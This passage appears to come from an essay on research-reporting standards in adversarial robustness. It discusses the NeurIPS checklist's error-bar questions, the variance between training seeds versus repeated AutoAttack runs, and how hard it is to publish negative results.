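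Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, criticizes "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist. He thinks it is reasonable to ask whether a result is stable, but objects to the growing list of statistical rules. The 2023 checklist included a question about whether authors had reported error bars, and the 2024 version added that they should state which sources of variation the bars capture.

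That addition is useful for robust training. Researchers could rerun AutoAttack five times on one network, report a spread of a few hundredths of a point and truthfully answer that they have error bars. Those error bars would be almost useless for judging the method, because the spread between training seeds is several times larger. A form would be harder to answer thoughtlessly if it required numbers, such as the number of training seeds, settings tried and GPU hours for both the new method and the baseline. Magnusson and colleagues also recommend publishing the answers with the paper so that readers can check them.

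Strict standards might also discourage new ideas. Many groups have spent years improving PGD training, so a promising new method that has had little tuning could lose its first fair comparison. Researchers can avoid this problem by claiming less at the start. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for highly original ideas that are too large to validate in one paper, although reviewers still expect strong support for every claim. A loss that adds 0.6 points to a known method would be unlikely to qualify, but its developers could present it as a preliminary result without claiming that it beats PGD training.

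Weak claims slow exploration too, because other groups build on them and have to include them as baselines. Correcting them takes much more work than publishing them. Pineau and colleagues observe that researchers in a field may want several teams to refute a finding before they change their minds, and Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing defences. The current NeurIPS guidelines count the evaluation of existing methods as original work, which should help. But they accept a negative result only if it is surprising and comes with a deeper analysis, so a plain report that a 0.6-point gain disappeared on retraining might still be hard to publish there.
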